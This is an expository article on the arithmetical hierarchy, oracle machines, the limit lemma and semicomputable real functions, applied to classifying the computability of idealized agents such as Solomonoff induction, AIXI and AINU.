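# The arithmetical hierarchy, oracle machines and limit computability in idealized agent models

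## What do the levels of uncomputability measure?

The arithmetical hierarchy classifies sets of natural numbers by the logical complexity of their definitions. Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski developed it in the 1940s. It belongs to computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems an algorithm can solve and how the unsolvable ones compare. Researchers also use it to compare idealized models of prediction and agency that no computer can run, since "not all incomputabilities are equal" (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of AIXI*). These models include Solomonoff induction, which forecasts by weighing every computable explanation of the data, and AIXI, an agent that plans its actions using such forecasts.

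Some problems that no computer can solve are further out of reach than others. Hofstra (2007), in the lecture notes *Recursion Theory*, gives the examples of determining whether a program will eventually halt on a given input and whether it will halt on every possible input. No algorithm answers either question for all programs. If a program does halt on a given input, though, we can confirm this by running it and waiting. We can't confirm in the same way that it halts on every input, because there are infinitely many inputs to try. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by differences of this kind.

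### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in the 1930s, is an idealized computer that follows a finite table of instructions to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. It has no time limit either, so a larger or faster computer cannot solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve. Other definitions of computation, such as register machines and Kleene's recursive functions, give exactly the same class of computable functions. Hofstra takes this agreement as strong evidence that the definition captures the informal idea of a mechanical procedure. The claim that it does is called Church's Thesis, and mathematics alone cannot prove it because the idea of a mechanical procedure has no formal definition.

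Programs are finite texts, so one can list them all and number them 0, 1, 2 and so on. "Program *e*" is the one with number *e*. The numbering lets a program take other programs as input, and there is a universal machine that receives *e* and *n* and simulates program *e* on input *n*.

A set of natural numbers, such as the primes, is computable if some Turing machine halts on every input with the right answer about membership. A set is recursively enumerable if some machine lists exactly its members, in any order. (Newer texts, among them the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, prefer "computably enumerable".) Equivalently, some machine halts on the members of the set and runs forever on everything else. We can turn a list into such a test by searching the list for the input and halting if it appears. We can turn a test into a list by running the test on the inputs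 0 to *k* for *k* steps each, printing every input on which it has halted, then raising *k* by one and repeating. Running the tests one after another would not work, because the machine would never get past the first non-member.

Emil Post observed in 1944 that a set is computable if both it and its complement are recursively enumerable. A program can decide whether a number is in the set by listing the members of both in parallel, because the number must eventually appear on one of the lists.

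A set is computable if a correct program for it exists, even if nobody knows which program that is. Hofstra lists deciding whether the decimal expansion of π contains *n* consecutive 7s, for a given *n*, as a problem of unknown status, but the set of such *n* is computable by this definition. A run of *n* sevens contains every shorter run, so the set consists either of all positive integers or of the integers from 1 up to some limit, and a trivial program decides each of these candidates. For the same reason, the hierarchy ranks infinite families of questions rather than single ones. A single yes-or-no question has no interesting level of its own, because either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" answers it correctly.

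The halting problem is the family of questions "does program *e* halt on input *n*?". Turing proved that no program answers all of them. Suppose some program did. We could then use it to build a program D that, on input *x*, first finds out whether program *x* halts on input *x*. D then loops forever if it does and halts if it does not. Since D is a program, it has some number *d*. When D runs on input *d*, it halts exactly if program *d* does not halt on *d*. But program *d* is D, so D halts on *d* exactly if D does not halt on *d*. This is a contradiction, so the supposed program does not exist.

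The set of pairs (*e*, *n*) for which program *e* halts on *n* is nevertheless recursively enumerable, because a machine can simulate every pair in parallel and list each one that halts. Its complement cannot be recursively enumerable, since Post's observation would then make the halting problem solvable. So a finite computation proves that a program halts whenever it does, but no machine is sure to find a proof for every program that runs forever.

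### Counting quantifiers

H(*e*, *n*, *s*) is the statement that program *e*, started on input *n*, halts within *s* steps. This relation is computable, because we can run the program for *s* steps and check whether it has halted. The halting problem is to decide whether H(*e*, *n*, *s*) holds for some *s*, and all of its difficulty comes from the quantifier "for some *s*".

The hierarchy generalizes this. A set A is Σn if there is a computable relation R such that *k* belongs to A exactly when

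∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … R(*k*, x₁, x₂, x₃, …, xₙ),

with *n* quantifiers that alternate between "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀), beginning with "there is". A set is Πn if it has a definition of the same kind beginning with "for all". It is Δn if it is both Σn and Πn. Many authors write Σ⁰ₙ, where the raised zero indicates that the variables stand for numbers rather than for sets of numbers.

Three rules cover most cases of counting quantifiers. Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind count as one, because a single number can encode a pair. Quantifiers with a computable bound ("for all *x* below 100") are not counted, because a machine can check finitely many cases. Negation exchanges ∃ and ∀, so the complement of a Σn set is Πn.

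At the lowest level, the Σ1 sets are the recursively enumerable ones, since a machine can confirm ∃x R(*k*, x) by trying one x after another. The Δ1 sets are the computable ones. Post observed that if a machine can list both a set and its complement, it can decide whether *k* is in the set by running the two lists side by side until *k* appears in one.

Four questions about a program show how the classification works. For the first two, let the program start on input 0.

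| Question about program *e* | Definition | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does it halt? | ∃s H(*e*, 0, s) | Σ1 |
| Does it run forever? | ∀s not H(*e*, 0, s) | Π1 |
| Does it halt on every input? | ∀n ∃s H(*e*, n, s) | Π2 |
| Does it halt on only finitely many inputs? | ∃u ∀n ∀s (if n > u, then not H(*e*, n, s)) | Σ2 |

In the last row, u is a bound such that the program never halts on any input larger than u. The two "for all" quantifiers merge, which leaves one alternation. Nobody can verify a proposed u by running the program, because that would mean watching infinitely many runs that never end. Finding inputs on which the program halts doesn't refute the claim that there are only finitely many, because however many are found, there may be no more.

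The level of a set is the lowest level of any formula that defines it, so a single formula gives only an upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the even numbers, defined by "there is a *y* with *y* + *y* = *x*". This formula has the form of a Σ1 definition, but *y* cannot exceed *x*, so the quantifier can be bounded and the set is computable.

Adding an unused quantifier to a definition does not change the set it defines, so every Σn set and every Πn set is also Δn+1. Kleene proved in 1943 that each new level also contains sets that have no shorter definition. Simpson's course notes *Degrees of Unsolvability* (2009) give a compact proof, which repeats the halting problem's diagonal argument at each level. For each *n* there is a universal Σn relation U(*e*, *m*), which yields every Σn set as *e* runs through the numbers. For *n* = 1, U(*e*, *m*) is "program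 *e* halts on *m*". The set of all *e* for which U(*e*, *e*) is false is Πn, because it is defined by negating a Σn relation. If it were also Σn, it would have a number *d* in the enumeration, and *d* would belong to the set exactly if it did not, so the set cannot be Σn.

The hierarchy does not contain every set. For example, the set of true sentences of arithmetic, encoded as numbers, is on no level because sentences can have any number of alternating quantifiers.

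### Oracle machines and the jump

So far the levels have measured the length of a definition, but they also measure how much outside help a computer would need. Turing's oracle machine, introduced in 1939, makes this idea of help precise. It is a Turing machine with an additional read-only tape that holds the answers to all questions of the form "is *n* in A?", for some fixed set A. The machine can look up any of these answers in a single step. The set A need not be computable. Oracle machines are a way to state precisely what would follow if one had the answers, and nobody proposes to build one.

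A halting oracle gives a machine the answers to the halting problem on a tape, so the machine can look up whether program *e* halts on input 17. To find out whether *e* fails to halt on some input, the machine checks input 0, then 1, then 2, and stops at the first input on which *e* runs forever. It can therefore confirm a "no" answer to the question "does *e* halt on every input?" in finite time, which it could not do without the oracle. It still cannot confirm a "yes" answer, because the search through the inputs never ends.

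A cleverer use of the halting oracle could not close that gap. The oracle settles halting for ordinary programs, but machines that use it have a halting problem of their own, which they cannot solve. Their programs are also finite texts with numbers, so one can repeat the construction of D with the oracle attached to every machine in the proof and reach the same contradiction.

The jump of a set A, written A′, is the halting problem for machines with an oracle for A, and no such machine can decide it. Repeated jumps from the empty set, which adds no power as an oracle, give 0′ (the ordinary halting problem), then 0″ (the halting problem for machines with an oracle for 0′), then 0‴ and so on, each strictly harder than the one before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the set of programs that halt on every input and the set of programs that halt on only finitely many inputs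 are both equivalent to 0″, meaning that an oracle for any one of these three sets is enough to decide the other two.

### Post's theorem

Post's theorem explains why problems with two quantifiers match the second jump. A set is Σ*n* exactly when a machine with an oracle for the (*n*−1)th jump can enumerate it. For *n* = 1 the machine has no oracle, which gives the earlier statement about Σ1. The step from one quantifier to two shows the idea behind the general proof.

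Suppose first that A is Σ2, so that *k* belongs to A exactly when ∃x ∀y R(*k*, x, y) for some computable R. For any *k* and x, we can write a program that tries y = 0, 1, 2, … and halts at the first y for which R(*k*, x, y) fails. The program runs forever exactly if ∀y R(*k*, x, y) is true. An ordinary machine cannot confirm this by running the program, but a machine with a halting oracle can check it. The machine with the oracle can then try x = 0, 1, 2, … and halt at the first x whose program runs forever. It halts exactly on the members of A, so A is recursively enumerable with the help of 0′.

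For the converse, suppose some machine with a halting oracle halts exactly on the members of A. A computation that halts has used only finitely many of the oracle's answers, which Simpson calls the finite use principle. So *k* belongs to A exactly if there is a finite record of a halting run on *k*, including the oracle's answers, and those answers are correct. We can computably check that each step follows from the last. We can also computably check a "halts" answer, because the record can include the number of steps the program takes to halt. A "runs forever" answer is correct if, for all *t*, the program has not halted within *t* steps. So *k* belongs to A exactly when *there is* a record such that *for all t* it passes these checks up to *t* steps, which is a Σ2 definition of A.

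The same proof, with every machine given an additional oracle, extends the result from each level to the next, so each further alternation of quantifiers requires one more jump. Applying the theorem to both a set and its complement shows that a set is Δn+1 exactly when a machine with the *n*th jump as its oracle can decide it. In particular, the Δ2 sets are those that a machine with a halting oracle can decide. They are also the limit computable sets, for which an ordinary program can revise its guesses about membership until they settle on the correct answer.

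### Hardness and completeness

A Σ2 definition of a problem shows that it is *at most* Σ2. Failing to find a simpler definition doesn't prove that none exists, so showing that the problem is *no easier* takes a different argument, usually a many-one reduction. A set B many-one reduces to a set A if there is a computable function *f* such that *k* is in B exactly when *f*(*k*) is in A. The function translates each question about B into a single question about A with the same answer, so if A were computable, B would be too.

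A set is hard for a level if every set on that level reduces to it, and complete if it is also on that level. The halting problem is Σ1-complete. Any recursively enumerable set has a program, number *i*, that halts exactly on its members, so deciding whether *k* is in the set reduces to deciding whether program *i* halts on *k*.

The two questions with two quantifiers are also complete for their levels. Any Π2 set can be defined by a formula ∀x ∃y R(*k*, x, y). Given *k*, we can write a program that on input x searches for a y with R(*k*, x, y) and halts when it finds one. This program halts on every input exactly if *k* is in the set, so "halts on every input" is Π2-hard, and hence Π2-complete.

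For a Σ2 set, with definition ∃x ∀y R(*k*, x, y), the translation needs one more twist. Write a program that on input *n* looks, for each x from 0 to *n*, for a y at which R(*k*, x, y) fails, and halts once it has found one for every such x. If *k* is in the set, some x has no failing y, and the program cannot halt on any input from that x onwards. If *k* is not in the set, the program halts everywhere. It halts on only finitely many inputs exactly if *k* is in the set, so this problem is Σ2-complete. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy at one point names the complementary problem, halting on infinitely many inputs, as Σ2-complete. That is a slip: the complement is Π2, and if it were Σ2-hard as well, every Σ2 set would be Π2.)

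Many-one reductions are stricter than oracle access. A machine with an oracle for A can decide the complement of A by reversing the oracle's answers, but a many-one reduction must preserve them. The distinction between Σn and Πn therefore matters for claims about hardness but not for claims about oracles.

"Hard" also means more than "not computable", so a proof that no program solves a problem does not show that the problem is Σ1-hard. Post asked in 1944 whether some recursively enumerable set lies strictly between the computable sets and the halting problem, and Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved in the 1950s that such sets exist.

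### Reading a claim such as "Δ3 and Π2-hard"

Results about ideal agents usually combine an upper and a lower bound. For instance, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) classifies AINU, an agent that acts optimally in one given environment, as Δ3 (the upper bound) and Π2-hard (the lower bound).

1. Identify the set. The levels apply to sets of numbers, so the agent has to become one. Leike encodes a policy as the set of all pairs of a history and the action that the policy takes after it.
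2. Take the plain level as the upper bound. Δ3 means that a machine with an oracle for 0″ could compute the policy. The usual proof is a formula and a count of its quantifiers.
3. Take the "hard" part as the lower bound. Π2-hard means that anyone who could look up the policy's actions could also decide which programs halt on every input. A halting oracle cannot decide that, so it cannot compute the policy either.
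4. Compare the two bounds, and check what each one covers. Here they meet as far as oracles are concerned, because deciding which programs halt on every input is already as hard as 0″. "Δ3 and Σ1-hard", which is Leike's entry for AIXI, leaves everything from 0′ to 0″ open. The two halves of a claim may also differ in scope: the upper bound for AINU holds in every environment of the class that Leike considers, while the lower bound holds for one environment built for the proof.

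## What can a machine decide if it may change its mind?

No program decides the halting problem, but a program can make guesses about it that are eventually right. At stage *s*, it runs a given program *e* on an input *n* for *s* steps, and outputs "yes" if *e* has halted by then and "no" if it has not. If *e* runs forever, every guess is correctly "no". If *e* halts at step one million, the guesses are wrong before stage one million and right from then on. The guess changes at most once, but there is no general way to tell whether a "no" is final.

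This is the simplest case of limit computability. A set A is limit computable if there is a computable function g(*k*, *s*) that guesses whether *k* is in A, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", such that for every *k* the guesses g(*k*, 0), g(*k*, 1), g(*k*, 2), … are all correct from some stage on. A program that computes such a function is called a guesser for A. Swapping "yes" and "no" turns a guesser for A into a guesser for its complement. The set of programs that run forever is therefore limit computable too, although no machine can list its members. Dartmouth's *Math 29* (2022) course notes use this example to show that some limit computable sets are not recursively enumerable.

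### Trial and error

Two papers in the March 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* introduced this way of deciding a set. One was Putnam's *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, a version of which had appeared as a New York University report in 1961. It relaxes an ordinary decision procedure in two ways. The machine may print several answers in a row, as long as there are finitely many and the last is correct, and nobody needs to be able to tell whether it has finished. Requiring an answer at every stage would define the same sets, because the machine can repeat its last one. Putnam called these sets trial-and-error predicates and described them as decidable by "empirical" means. Someone who always accepts the latest answer makes finitely many mistakes and is right from then on, but is never sure of having reached that point.

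Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, defined the same idea for problems in general. An algorithm solves a problem in the limit if it makes an endless sequence of guesses that, from some point on, are all correct and all the same. The second condition matters when a problem has several correct answers, since a program that alternates forever between two of them never settles on one. Gold's definition also covers functions and the identification of an unknown object from data, which became a starting point for the theory of learning in the limit.

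Finding a shortest program that produces a finite table of required outputs from given inputs shows how the definition works for functions. The machine's first guess is a program that contains the table. It then runs all shorter programs in parallel and changes its guess whenever a program shorter than the current guess has produced every required output. Only finitely many programs are shorter than the first guess, so the guess changes finitely often, and the final guess is a program of minimal length. Schubert (1974), in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*, proved that problems of this kind are solvable in the limit although no algorithm solves them.

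### The limit lemma

A set has a guesser exactly when a machine with a halting oracle can decide it. This is the limit lemma, which logicians credit to Joseph Shoenfield's *On degrees of unsolvability* (1959). *On the Sizes of DPDAs, PDAs, LBAs* (Beigel and Gasarch, 2015) gives a particularly short proof. Researchers at Saarland University have checked the lemma in the proof assistant Coq.

**From the oracle to guesses.** Suppose a machine M with a halting oracle decides A. An ordinary program, the guesser, can approximate the oracle. At stage *s*, it runs M on *k* for *s* steps, and when M asks whether a program halts, it answers "yes" if that program halts within *s* steps and "no" otherwise. If M halts in that time, the guesser outputs M's result. If not, it outputs "no".

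Some guesses will be wrong, because M may have received the answer "runs forever" about a program that halts later. But the true run of M on *k* ends after finitely many steps, so it looks up only finitely many programs, and each of those that halts does so after a finite number of steps. Once *s* is larger than all these step counts and the length of the true run, every answer M receives is correct. The simulated run is then identical to the true one, so the guess is right from this stage on.

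**From guesses to the oracle.** Suppose g is a guesser for A. For any *k* and *s*, we can write a program that tries *t* = *s*, *s* + 1, *s* + 2, … and halts at the first *t* for which g(*k*, *t*) differs from g(*k*, *t* + 1). The program halts exactly if the guess about *k* changes after stage *s*. A machine with a halting oracle can check whether it halts without running it. The machine checks *s* = 0, 1, 2, … until it finds an *s* after which the guess never changes, then outputs g(*k*, *s*). The search must end because the guesses settle.

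By Post's theorem, a machine with a halting oracle can decide exactly the Δ2 sets, so the limit computable sets are the Δ2 sets. Putnam proved this equivalence directly from the quantifiers. If g is a guesser for A, then *k* is in A exactly if there is an *s* such that g(*k*, *t*) = 1 for all *t* ≥ *s*, which is a Σ2 definition. Since the guesses must settle on one answer, *k* is also in A exactly if for every *s* there is a later *t* with g(*k*, *t*) = 1, which is a Π2 definition.

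For the converse, suppose A is Δ2. Then A and its complement both have Σ2 definitions, which give two computable tests. If *k* is in A, some number *a* passes the first test against every *b*, and no number passes the second against every *b*. If *k* is not in A, the reverse holds. At stage *s*, the guesser runs both tests on every *a* below *s* against every *b* below *s*, and finds the smallest *a* that has failed exactly one of them. It outputs "yes" if that *a* failed the second test, and "no" otherwise. Let *a\** be the smallest number that never fails the correct test (the first if *k* is in A, the second if not). Every smaller number eventually fails both tests, while *a\** eventually fails only the wrong one, so from some stage on the guesser picks *a\** and guesses correctly.

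Each guess can also take very little computation. As Beigel and Gasarch point out, a guesser can run its simulation far more slowly than the stage number grows, which delays the correct answer but does not prevent it. Using a powerful machine to produce each guess therefore does not help with the remaining difficulty of knowing when the guesses have settled.

### Why there is no general stopping rule

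A modulus of convergence for a guesser is a function m such that the guess about *k* never changes after stage m(*k*), which may be later than the stage of the last change. If m is computable, an ordinary program can decide whether *k* is in A by computing m(*k*), running the guesser up to that stage and outputting its guess. So if A is not computable, no guesser for A has a computable modulus.

For the halting guesser, such a bound would limit how long a program can run before it halts. Any program still running after that time would run forever, so we could decide the halting problem by waiting until then. No ordinary program can therefore compute such a bound, although one exists as a mathematical function and a machine with a halting oracle can compute it, as the second half of the proof above shows.

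The same argument rules out computable stopping rules based only on past guesses, such as stopping once the guess has stayed the same for a thousand stages, or for ten times as long as it took to reach the last change. If such a rule always stopped, and always on the correct answer, the guesser and the rule together would be an ordinary decision procedure. A rule can still work for some inputs. In the halting example, a "yes" is always final, but no computable rule recognizes every final "no". *Limiting recursion and the arithmetic hierarchy* (Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur, 1975) contrasts this with an ordinary unbounded search, which halts when it succeeds.

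### A question that defeats every guesser

The set of programs that halt on only finitely many inputs has no guesser. A natural attempt would output "infinitely many" at each stage where the program halts on a new input, and "finitely many" at every other stage. This settles on the correct answer if there are finitely many such inputs, but if there are infinitely many, the guess keeps changing forever.

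To see that no other method does better, suppose that g is a guesser for this set. Write a program *e* that, on input *n*, computes g(*e*, *n*), the guess at stage *n* about *e* itself. The program halts if this guess is "finitely many" and loops forever if it is "infinitely many". The recursion theorem, a standard result that Simpson also states for machines with oracles, lets a program use its own number in this way.

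If the guesses about *e* settle on "finitely many", then *e* halts on every input past some point, so it halts on infinitely many inputs. If they settle on "infinitely many", then *e* loops on every input past some point, so it halts on only finitely many. The final guess is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that g is a guesser.

The hierarchy gives the same result, because a Σ2-complete set such as this one cannot be Δ2.

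A program can still produce outputs that settle exactly when *e* halts on finitely many inputs. It outputs the *number* of inputs on which it has so far seen *e* halt, and this number grows forever if there are infinitely many. Criscuolo and colleagues proved that every Σ2 set has a program like this, whose outputs on *k* settle exactly when *k* is in the set. A guesser for a Δ2 set must also settle on non-members.

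### Counting the changes

Some limit computable sets require more changes of guess than others. A recursively enumerable set needs at most one, from "no" to "yes". Deciding whether program *e* halts on input 0 but not on input 1 takes at most two. The guess starts as "no", becomes "yes" if *e* halts on 0 first, and returns to "no" if *e* later halts on 1.

Putnam asked which sets have a guesser that never makes more than some fixed number of changes, whatever the input. They are the Boolean combinations of recursively enumerable sets, that is, the sets built from finitely many of them with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose first that A has a guesser that makes at most *c* changes. For each *i*, we can run the guesser to confirm that its guess about *k* changes at least *i* times and is "yes" right after the *i*th change (or, for *i* = 0, that its first guess is "yes"). This condition is therefore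 recursively enumerable, and so is the condition that there are at least *i* + 1 changes. Then *k* is in A exactly if, for some *i* from 0 to *c*, the first condition holds and the second does not, so A is a Boolean combination of recursively enumerable sets.

Conversely, any Boolean combination of recursively enumerable sets is a finite union of differences *A* \ *B*, where *A* and *B* are recursively enumerable. To guess whether *k* is in the combination, a guesser lists the members of all these sets in parallel and answers according to which sets *k* has appeared in so far. With *n* differences there are at most 2*n* sets, and each can change the guess at most once, when *k* appears in it, so the guess changes at most 2*n* times.

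Putnam needed this result for a problem in logic. Andrzej Mostowski had looked for a consistent formula of predicate logic that is false over the natural numbers whenever its predicates are interpreted as Boolean combinations of recursively enumerable ones. Logicians already knew that every consistent formula is true under some interpretation with Δ2 predicates, a result that *On the arithmetical complexity of models* traces to work by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays in 1939. Putnam proved that no formula of the kind Mostowski sought exists, at least for logic without an equality sign.

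The proof encodes the missing stopping point in the input. It represents each object *i* by a number that encodes both *i* and the first stage at which all guesses about objects up to *i* have settled. If a number encodes the wrong stage, it counts as another copy of object 0. A guesser can trust the encoded stages until it finds a wrong one. It therefore changes its guess about a predicate of *n* objects at most *n* times.

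The permitted number of changes may also depend on the input. An example is the question "does program *e* halt on an odd number of the inputs below *n*?". The guess starts as "no" and changes each time *e* halts on another of these inputs, so it changes at most *n* times. No fixed bound works for all *n*. Simpson calls a function boundedly limit-recursive if it has a guesser and a computable function of the input that bounds the number of changes.

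A bound on the number of changes is much weaker than a bound on when they happen. The halting guesser never changes more than once, and the halting problem is still undecidable. If we knew the *exact* number of changes for an input, we could run the guesser until it had made that many and output the result. Simpson uses this to show how many oracle answers are needed to compute a function when the number of changes is bounded. If the guess about *k* changes at most *c* times, a machine can use the oracle to check whether it changes at least once, at least twice, and so on up to *c*. These answers give the exact number, so the machine can compute in advance a limit on how many oracle answers it needs. A machine for an arbitrary Δ2 set may have no limit that can be computed in advance.

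Simpson notes that some limit computable functions have no computable bound on how often the guesses change. A diagonal construction gives a set with this property. Let each number *k* encode two programs, a proposed guesser G and a proposed bound B. The guess about *k* is "no" until B halts on *k* and outputs a number *n*. It is then the opposite of G's latest guess about *k* until G has changed that guess more than *n* times, after which it stays fixed. The guess about *k* settles whatever G and B are, so these guesses define a limit computable set. But if G were a guesser for this set and B a correct bound on its changes, the final guess about *k* would be the opposite of G's final guess, so G would be wrong about *k*.

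### Limits of limits

A set outside Δ2 may still be computable by nested limits. Two limits are enough for the set of programs that halt on only finitely many inputs. The guess g(*e*, *u*, *s*) is "yes" if, within *s* steps, program *e* halts on no input *x* with *u* < *x* ≤ *s*, and "no" otherwise. For fixed *u*, the guess changes at most once as *s* grows, and it settles on "yes" exactly when *e* halts on no input larger than *u*. The second limit is taken over these settled answers as *u* grows. They are "yes" from the largest halting input on if *e* halts on finitely many inputs, and "no" for every *u* if it halts on infinitely many.

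Schubert defined such repeated limits in 1974 but left their exact levels open. A year later, Criscuolo and colleagues proved that *k* nested limits give exactly the Δk+1 sets. Their proof applies the limit lemma repeatedly. The lemma still holds if every machine in it has an extra oracle, so a set decidable with 0″ is the limit of guesses computable with 0′. Each of those guesses is itself the limit of ordinary computable guesses, which gives two nested limits for Δ3. Some natural questions about programs require three nested limits. For example, the set of programs that halt on exactly the members of some computable set is Σ3-complete, according to Dartmouth's *Chapter 7 Supplemental Notes* (2011), so it is in Δ4 but not in Δ3.

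Schubert interpreted a double limit as a growing community of guessers running at once, one for each value of *u*. All but finitely many of them settle on the correct answer. With a single limit, one can follow the latest guess and be wrong only finitely often, but Criscuolo and colleagues point out that there is no comparable strategy for a double limit. In the example above, a computable rule might choose a value of *u* to follow at each stage *s*. If the resulting guesses always settled on the correct answer, they would form an ordinary guesser for the programs that halt on only finitely many inputs, and no such guesser exists.

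## What does it mean to compute a probability from below or in the limit?

Unlike the answer to whether something belongs to a set, a probability may be a real number with infinitely many digits, and a program that halts can print only finitely many of them. Computing a probability therefore means approximating it, and approximations differ in what they guarantee. "The value is within 0.01 of 0.37" is more informative than "the value is at least 0.36", while "the latest guess is 0.37" guarantees nothing about the value.

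### Four kinds of approximation

The functions here take a finite input x, such as a string or the number of a program, and return a real number f(x). *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) classifies them by how a program φ can approximate them. The program takes x and a positive integer *k*, and always halts and outputs a rational number φ(x, *k*).

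A function f is estimable if some computable function φ(*x*, *k*) is within 1/*k* of f(*x*) for every *x* and every positive integer *k*. Suppose f(*e*) is 2⁻ᵗ if program *e* halts at step *t*, and 0 if it never halts. An algorithm can estimate f(*e*) by running the program for *k* steps. If the program halts in that time, the algorithm outputs the exact value. Otherwise it outputs 0, which is wrong by less than 2⁻ᵏ and therefore by less than 1/*k*.

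A function f is lower semicomputable if some computable function φ(x, *k*) never decreases as *k* grows and converges to f(x). The probability that program *e* halts when it can toss coins is an example. We can run *e* for *k* steps on every sequence of *k* tosses and output the proportion of sequences on which it has halted. This function is not estimable. For a program that tosses no coins, the probability is 0 or 1, so an algorithm that estimated it to within 1/3 would solve the halting problem.

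Upper semicomputable is the mirror image, with upper bounds that never increase. The probability that the coin-tossing program runs forever is an example.

Finally, f is limit computable if the outputs of some φ converge to f(x), from either side or both. For example, let f(*e*) be 1 if *e* halts on input 0 but not on input 1, and 0 otherwise. The outputs may go from 0 to 1 and back to 0. If f were lower semicomputable, a machine could confirm the value 1 by waiting for a lower bound above 1/2. For programs known to halt on input 0, this would confirm that they run forever on input 1, which no machine can do in general. If f were upper semicomputable, a machine could confirm the value 0. For programs known to run forever on input 1, this would confirm that they also run forever on input 0, which is again impossible in general.

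Wyeth and colleagues show that every estimable function is lower semicomputable by subtracting 1/*k* from the *k*th estimate and keeping the largest result so far. Adding 1/*k* and keeping the smallest gives upper bounds. Conversely, a function that is both lower and upper semicomputable is estimable, because we can compute both bounds until they are less than 1/*k* apart. The equivalence is the counterpart of Post's observation about listing a set and its complement. *On the Arithmetic Complexity of the Bandwidth of Bandlimited Signals* (2022) includes the same equivalence for single real numbers.

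Many authors call estimable functions "computable", but Wyeth and colleagues find this term ambiguous. It isn't ambiguous for functions whose values are whole numbers, because rounding an estimate within 1/3 gives the exact value.

Even a single number can be lower semicomputable without being estimable. According to *Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012), Turing remarked in 1936 that a computable, bounded, increasing sequence need not have a computable limit, and Ernst Specker constructed one with a noncomputable limit in 1949. One version starts at 0 and adds 2⁻ⁱ when program *i* halts. If we could estimate the limit, we could wait until the sum was certain to be less than 2⁻ⁱ below it. If program *i* had not halted by then, it never would, because adding 2⁻ⁱ would push the sum past the limit. A method for estimating this number to any desired precision would therefore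 solve the halting problem.

### Why a total of one helps

A probability measure on sequences assigns to each finite string x the probability ν(x) that a random sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and the probability of each string equals the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol extensions. For a semimeasure, that sum may also be less than the probability of the string.

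A lower semicomputable measure is also estimable. There are finitely many strings of a given length, and their probabilities sum to exactly 1. We can estimate the probability of one of them to within 1/*k* by improving the lower bounds for all of them until the bounds sum to more than 1 − 1/*k*. The total shortfall is then less than 1/*k*, so each bound is within 1/*k* of the true probability. For example, if the bounds for 00, 01, 10 and 11 have reached 0.24, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.26, they sum to 0.99, so each is within 0.01 of the true value.

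For a semimeasure this argument fails, because we don't know the total. For example, a machine might toss a coin until the first tail, printing a 1 for each head and a 0 for the tail. If there were *n* heads, it then runs program *n*, and prints zeros forever if that program halts. The probability that its output begins with *n* ones and two zeros is 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ if program *n* halts, and 0 if it does not. These probabilities form a lower semicomputable semimeasure, but estimating them closely enough would solve the halting problem. Solomonoff's prior is also a semimeasure but not a measure, so the argument fails for it too.

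### Why quotients lose the lower bound

To predict the next symbol *a* after a string x, we need the conditional probability ν(x*a*)/ν(x). Suppose that the numerator and the denominator are both lower semicomputable, so we can compute lower bounds that converge to each. A better bound on the numerator raises the quotient of the bounds and a better bound on the denominator lowers it, so the quotient can move in both directions. If ν(x) is positive, the quotient still converges to the conditional probability, which is therefore limit computable.

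In general we can't say more than that. Let f(*e*) be 2 if program *e* halts on input 0 and 1 if not, and let g(*e*) be the same for input 1. Both are lower semicomputable. If *e* never halts on input 0, the quotient f/g is 1/2 if *e* halts on input 1 and 1 if it doesn't, so a lower bound above 1/2 would confirm that *e* never halts on input 1. If *e* never halts on input 1, the quotient is 2 if *e* halts on input 0 and 1 if it doesn't, so an upper bound below 2 would confirm that *e* never halts on input 0. No algorithm can confirm non-halting in all such cases, so the quotient is neither lower nor upper semicomputable.

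### Two definitions that come apart

In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) connect real-valued functions to the hierarchy in another way. They give f the level of the set of all pairs (x, q), with q rational, for which f(x) > q. They call f computable if this set is Δ1, lower semicomputable if it is Σ1, upper semicomputable if it is Π1 and limit computable if it is Δ2. They also describe limit computable functions as those with a convergent program φ, treating the two conditions as equivalent, but two examples show that they are not.

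Let f(*e*) be 2⁻ᴺ, where *N* is the number of inputs on which program *e* halts, or 0 if *e* halts on infinitely many. Another program can start with output 1, run *e* on more and more inputs for longer and longer, and halve its output each time *e* halts on a new input. Its outputs fall towards f(*e*), so f is upper semicomputable, in the sense that a program can approximate it from above, and hence limit computable.

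For q = 1/8, the statement f(*e*) > q means that *e* halts on at most two inputs, which is a Π1 condition. Other positive values of q also give Π1 conditions. For q = 0, the statement means that *e* halts on only finitely many inputs, which is a Σ2-complete condition. The set of pairs (*e*, q) with f(*e*) > q is therefore not Π1, or even Δ2. By the definition through pairs, f is not limit computable, although a simple program approaches its value from above.

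The second example concerns addition. According to the LessWrong post *the arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, calculating an agent's expected reward with Solomonoff induction involves sums and products, so the classes in a useful classification should be closed under both operations. Let f(*e*) be √2 + 2⁻ᵗ if program *e* halts at step *t*, and √2 if it never halts.

An ordinary program can decide whether f(*e*) > q for every rational q. If q is below √2, the answer is yes. If q is above √2, the program finds a *T* with √2 + 2⁻ᵀ < q and runs *e* for *T* steps. If *e* has not halted by then, f(*e*) is below q. If *e* has halted, the program knows *t* and can compare √2 + 2⁻ᵗ with q by computing enough digits, since an irrational number never equals q. For example, f(*e*) > 1.5 exactly when *e* halts within three steps, because √2 + 1/8 is about 1.539 and √2 + 1/16 is about 1.477.

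So f is Δ1 in the sense of pairs, and so is the constant 2 − √2. Their sum is 2 + 2⁻ᵗ if *e* halts and 2 if it does not. Deciding whether the sum is greater than q = 2 would therefore decide whether *e* halts, so the comparison is undecidable. Under the definition through pairs, adding a constant can thus make a computable function uncomputable. The sum is still estimable, because we can estimate both terms and add the results.

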